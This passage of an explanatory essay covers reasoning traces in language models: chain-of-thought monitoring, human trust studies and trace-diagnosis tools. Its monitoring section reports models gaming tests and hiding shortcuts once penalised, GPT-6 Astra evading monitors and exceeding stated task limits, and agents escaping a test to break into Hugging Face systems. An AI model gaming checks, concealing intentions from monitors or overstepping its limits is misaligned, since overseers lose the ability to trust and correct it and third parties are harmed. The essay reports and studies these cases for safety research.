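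The limit also depends on the network's design. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, like the recursive Sudoku solvers. More repetitions let a model do longer chains of calculation before it has to write anything. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called an earlier report about the technique confused, but according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026), he did not deny that the model used greater depth. Several of the safety experts in Fortune's article worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

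### Monitoring the written reasoning

AI companies use the written reasoning of large language models to look for misbehaviour. A monitor, usually another language model, reads the text and flags problems such as a plan to cheat on a test. The reasoning doesn't have to be completely faithful for this purpose. A trace can leave out most of the steps and still be useful if it mentions the plan.

The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes a 2025 OpenAI study in which GPT-4o monitored a stronger model during training. In one case, the model had to write a function and made it simply return "true", because the tests checked only that the program finished. The model often stated such intentions explicitly in its written reasoning, and the monitor did better when it could read this reasoning than when it saw only the actions. When the researchers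 penalised the model for writing about its shortcuts, it kept taking them, but the text became less informative. Training that rewards only the answer does not discourage a model from writing down such intentions, but training that also scores the text does. Later in 2025, Pachocki and other researchers described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that this had become a practical problem. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack, describes "a substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models. The card defines monitorability as the extent to which the written reasoning contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour (*Astra is hard to monitor*). This resembles a hint test, except that the text has to reveal misconduct instead of a hint. *OpenAI launches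 Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that Astra can also sometimes evade monitors, though not yet consistently on harder problems.

The necessity argument predicts the exception for harder problems. OpenAI likewise thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. But the exception may not last. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes a later OpenAI system card in which GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. He expects monitoring to have little value where it matters, either now or soon.

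OpenAI also measured how well models can change their written reasoning on request. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that when the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking changed it as instructed 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. If a model can change its written reasoning on request, that reasoning is less likely to be an unavoidable by-product of its computation. However, this ability is only indirect evidence of a problem. The Russian outlet Инк describes OpenAI research in which models with more control over their reasoning were not always harder to monitor.

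How bad this is depends partly on how often a model misbehaves. OpenAI says that Astra violates security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many of the more serious warnings, according to Financial Express. This is reassuring only if the warnings don't depend on the written reasoning, because less informative reasoning would then lower the count too.

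Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute show that a model's written reasoning is useful but easy to read too much into. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, Astra often acknowledged the limits of its assignment in its reasoning and then went beyond them. An observer who saw only the actions might have assumed that the model had overlooked the limits. But the behaviour became much rarer when the testers stated explicitly that anything not listed was out of bounds. Evidently, acknowledging the limits earlier had not meant that the model would treat them as firm.

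Written reasoning has also helped people investigate a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, led one of the independent investigations. According to Infobae, he wrote that the investigation would have been much harder without transcripts of the agents' reasoning.

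Инк reports that newer OpenAI models increasingly solve difficult tasks without writing out the intermediate steps, because of their greater ability but also because of their architecture, training methods and the wish to save computation. In earlier OpenAI research, a fairly small model with a long chain of thought could sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computation, so a company that answers millions of requests has a financial reason to prefer the less transparent option. OpenAI's researchers conclude that monitors should examine actions, results and the network's internal activity as well as the written reasoning.

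### Summaries in place of raw traces

Most users of closed models can't read the text that these monitors read. Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish the unfiltered tokens that a model writes before its answer from an explanation produced afterwards. DeepSeek-R1 shows its full trace, which often runs to several pages even for a simple problem. OpenAI's o1 hides its trace and sometimes provides a cleaned-up summary.

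Summarizing a model's reasoning can lose more information. A summary may accurately describe raw text that did not produce the answer, or it may omit a step that did. For a puzzle, it could keep the successful deductions and drop the failed guesses, leaving something like a solution-only sequence. The reader then couldn't tell whether the model had recovered from a mistake or never made one. Similarly, if a hint test uses the summary and the hint is missing, either the model left it out of its reasoning or it was lost in summarizing, and only someone with access to the raw trace can find out which.

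## Do people judge answers better when they can read the trace?

A user who can read a language model's raw trace has more information than one who gets a summary, but may not judge the answer any better. Suppose an AI gives ten right answers and ten wrong ones, and a reader who sees only the answers accepts six of each. If the traces lead the reader to accept eight of each, the reader trusts the AI more but judges no better, because half of the accepted answers are still wrong. If the reader accepts eight right answers and still six wrong ones, the traces have helped. A study therefore has to count the right and wrong answers that readers accept separately.

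### Judging exam answers with and without a trace

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems they expected to be too hard for their participants. DeepSeek-R1 answered physics, chemistry and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and high-school graduates judged its answers. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a small bonus for every correct judgement.

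The researchers randomly assigned about 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four saw the answer with one addition, which was the raw trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards. False trust, in the last column, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | False trust |
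|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read the raw trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation, which the authors attribute to the participants' limited knowledge. These figures don't fit the paper's conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct.

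The paper also reports recall (the share of right answers that people accepted) and precision (the share of accepted answers that were right). Since half of the answers were wrong, these imply that

wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

This gives about 53% for the answer alone (0.609 × 0.467 / 0.533) and 55% for the raw trace (0.760 × 0.421 / 0.579). The paper's tables differ slightly, but with either set of figures, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and hardly changed acceptance of wrong ones.

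The sample is too small to prove the opposite claim, that traces inform people. People accepted 75 of 100 right answers with the trace and 58 of 96 without it, a difference of 14.6 points with a 95% margin of error of about 13. For wrong answers the difference is close to zero, with a margin of 14. Acceptance rose 14.8 points more for right answers than for wrong ones. This is the important comparison, but its margin is 19. Even these margins are probably too narrow, because they treat all the judgements as independent when each person made eight.

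The published significance tests all use the group that saw arguments for and against as the reference, so none compares the trace with the answer alone. Compared with that group, people who saw only the answer made fewer correct judgements (p = 0.032), and people who saw only a favourable argument accepted more wrong answers (p = 0.017). For both comparisons, simpler calculations in the same appendix give intervals that are consistent with no difference.

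People judged 60.5% of answers correctly with the raw trace and 60.4% with the two-sided arguments, although Palod and colleagues say that only the two-sided arguments genuinely improved people's judgement. The trace mainly stopped people from rejecting right answers. The two-sided arguments did more to stop them from accepting wrong ones, which is more valuable when a wrong answer can do serious harm.

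The best evidence of persuasion comes from a follow-up question, which asked whether the trace had helped the participant understand how the AI reached its answer. From the published percentages one can work out the acceptance rates for each reply:

| Participant's view of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful (113 judgements) | 89% | 84% |
| Not helpful (87 judgements) | 53% | 22% |

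People who found a trace helpful accepted nearly every answer, while people who did not were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A convincing trace may make people less critical. However, participants judged the answer before they rated the trace, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion. A confusing trace may also be a useful warning, since 56% of the traces that people found unhelpful led to wrong answers.

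Prior knowledge seems to matter too. Among people who said they couldn't solve a problem, 58.9% of judgements were correct with the trace and 46.7% without it. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, 63.6% were correct with the trace and 80.0% without it. These comparisons split an already small sample three ways.

The experiment is also artificial because its AI is wrong half the time. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, false trust would be under 4% with the trace. But people would also reject a quarter of the right answers, and only 74% of their judgements would be correct, compared with 95% if they accepted every answer. People would probably adapt to a more reliable AI, so we can't use the experiment to predict how useful traces are in ordinary use.

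### Which errors do readers miss?

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in the reasoning itself. Each of their 800 participants saw one picture with a moral scenario, a model's written reasoning about it, and a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers first checked the reasoning for errors, then left some of it intact and altered the rest by removing an important step or adding a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

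| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Park and colleagues conclude that trust mostly reflects agreement with the verdict. Ratings of trust and agreement had a correlation of 0.82, which isn't very surprising, because agreeing with a verdict and trusting the system to make similar ones are nearly the same thing. People did take the reasoning into account, since a contradiction or an invented detail lowered trust by about a point. But participants who missed a planted error gave an average trust rating of 3.12, almost the same as for clean reasoning, while those who reported one gave 1.99.

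When the researchers added expressions such as "definitely" and "without doubt", reports of errors fell from 47.0% to 40.5%, but average trust stayed at 2.70.

Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice, probably because an omission, unlike a contradiction, does not appear on the page. They were also the most common error Park and colleagues found in unaltered reasoning from six models. Some of these omissions may be harmless, because people also leave out steps they consider too obvious to mention. The same six models also had trouble finding planted omissions. Prompting specifically for missing steps raised detection to 90% but also produced false alarms on half of the clean examples.

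A flaw in the reasoning doesn't necessarily mean that the answer is wrong. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), which studies models as judges, calls flawed reasoning with a correct answer the most critical case, because rejecting the answer would be a mistake. In the maze experiments of Valmeekam and colleagues, a reader who rejected every path with an illegal line in its trace would have rejected more than half of one model's correct paths.

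### Easy to read and useful to read

Readers may also misjudge which parts of a trace influenced the rest. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had written for simple arithmetic word problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the next sentence again. Eighty people with university degrees then tried to identify which of four sentences had changed the continuation when removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

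In one example, the model writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model began the next part differently. A more obvious guess is the earlier sentence giving the distance, but the model can do without it because the original question gives the distance too. The test therefore measures influence on the wording of the next sentence, which can differ from logical support for the answer. It is good evidence that people can't predict how a sentence affects the model, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand the argument.

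People also find raw traces unpleasant to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned four small language models on questions about which events overlapped in time. They used four kinds of training trace: raw DeepSeek-R1 traces, summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, and correct traces generated by a program. The raw traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases. The program's traces did worse than the summaries and explanations.

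Four groups of 25 people then each read five examples of one kind of trace, with nearly the opposite result. They rated whether they could follow each step without confusion on a five-point scale. The raw traces scored 3.46, the explanations 4.28, the summaries 4.54 and the program's traces 4.84. Raw traces also scored 4.65 for mental demand, against 2.31 for the program's. (The paper calls these figures medians, but they are probably averages, given the decimals.) The raw traces and the program's traces differed by a statistically significant amount on every measure of interpretability.

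The exam study suggests, however, that such opinions are a poor guide to usefulness. Participants found 56.5% of the raw traces helpful, the lowest share for any type of explanation, yet the group that saw raw traces tied for the most correct judgements. Participants found 83% of the favourable arguments helpful, but the group that saw those arguments accepted the most wrong answers.

Researchers can also measure legibility by testing whether a weaker model can use the trace. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models longer and longer opening portions of a stronger model's trace and let them finish the problem from each one. They used about 84,000 traces from 12 models. A trace scores well if the weaker model does well on average across these portions, so a trace that jumps to the answer near the end scores badly.

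More accurate models tend to write less useful traces, with a reported correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model came 11th out of 12 for usefulness, but the third and fourth most accurate, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, came first and third. The overall ranks of the 12 models give a correlation of only about −0.17, which could easily be due to chance. Several of the models with the most useful traces wrote at length, repeated themselves and often backtracked, all of which people tend to dislike. A trace that helps a small model may therefore be a poor one for a human reader.

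### Tools for finding the faulty step

Human readers have particular trouble with backtracking. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, asked nine experienced users to find the errors in a long trace. Several complained that it was long and repetitive, and four couldn't connect premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or changed direction. This counts against the view that written search solves both problems of one-shot prediction, because the backtracking that lets a model recover from errors can also make its reasoning harder to follow.

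Their tool, ReasonDiag, divides a trace into sentences and identifies which earlier sentences each one relies on. It compares factual claims with web sources and translates logical steps into formulas that an automated solver can check. A diagram then marks suspect steps in red and connects them to the later steps that depend on them.

Chen and colleagues tested the tool on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences. It found 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of its warnings were correct. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66%, and 43% of its warnings were correct. Chen and colleagues chose to accept more false alarms because a user can check a short list of flagged sentences more easily than search a whole trace for an error the tool missed. But a user who trusts every warning without checking it will reject a lot of sound reasoning.

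In one session, a mathematics student used the tool on a 97-step arithmetic trace. She followed the red line from the final answer back to a borrowing mistake, where the model had failed to reduce the thousands digit. She also saw that the model had reached an impossible digit, 10, and had gone back several times to change earlier digits. Sixteen users rated the tool an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps, but the study had no plain-text comparison group and didn't score how accurately users judged the answers.

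It may be easier to have the model write a more orderly trace from the start. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) prompts a model to label the goal, premises and result of each step, and to include everything a reader needs to check that step on its own. If a user corrects a step, the model keeps the earlier steps and continues from the correction. The user thus acts as the verifier in a backtracking search, finding the error and choosing which step to return to. Participants rated this format as more useful and easier to use than ordinary written reasoning, and the model solved mathematical problems about as well with either format.

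*ReTrace* (2025) tests interactive diagrams of reasoning traces with more demanding tasks. Participants summarise the model's strategy, find the step at which it became confident, identify any checks it made, and judge whether the final answer is correct. These tasks can reveal whether someone has understood a trace, which a rating can't.

### What about formal search traces?

These experiments with human readers all used reasoning in ordinary language rather than formal search traces, such as an A\* log or the Sudoku transcripts of Giannoulis and colleagues. They therefore don't directly test the claim that such traces make a solver easier to interpret. The closest material is the program-generated traces in the study by Bhambri and colleagues. People found those the easiest to follow, but these traces only pick out the relevant facts from a passage and contain no search with dead ends.

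The best test would use claims that a problem has no solution, since people can check a finished grid or path without the trace. In Countdown with four numbers, for example, a model might output that a target cannot be reached, with a search trace that skips one branch. Every line of the trace could be correct, and the only error would be the omission, the type of error that Park and colleagues found hardest for people to notice. A program that applies the rules could list the missing moves. An experiment could give people complete and incomplete searches, with and without this program, and count how many false claims of impossibility they accept.
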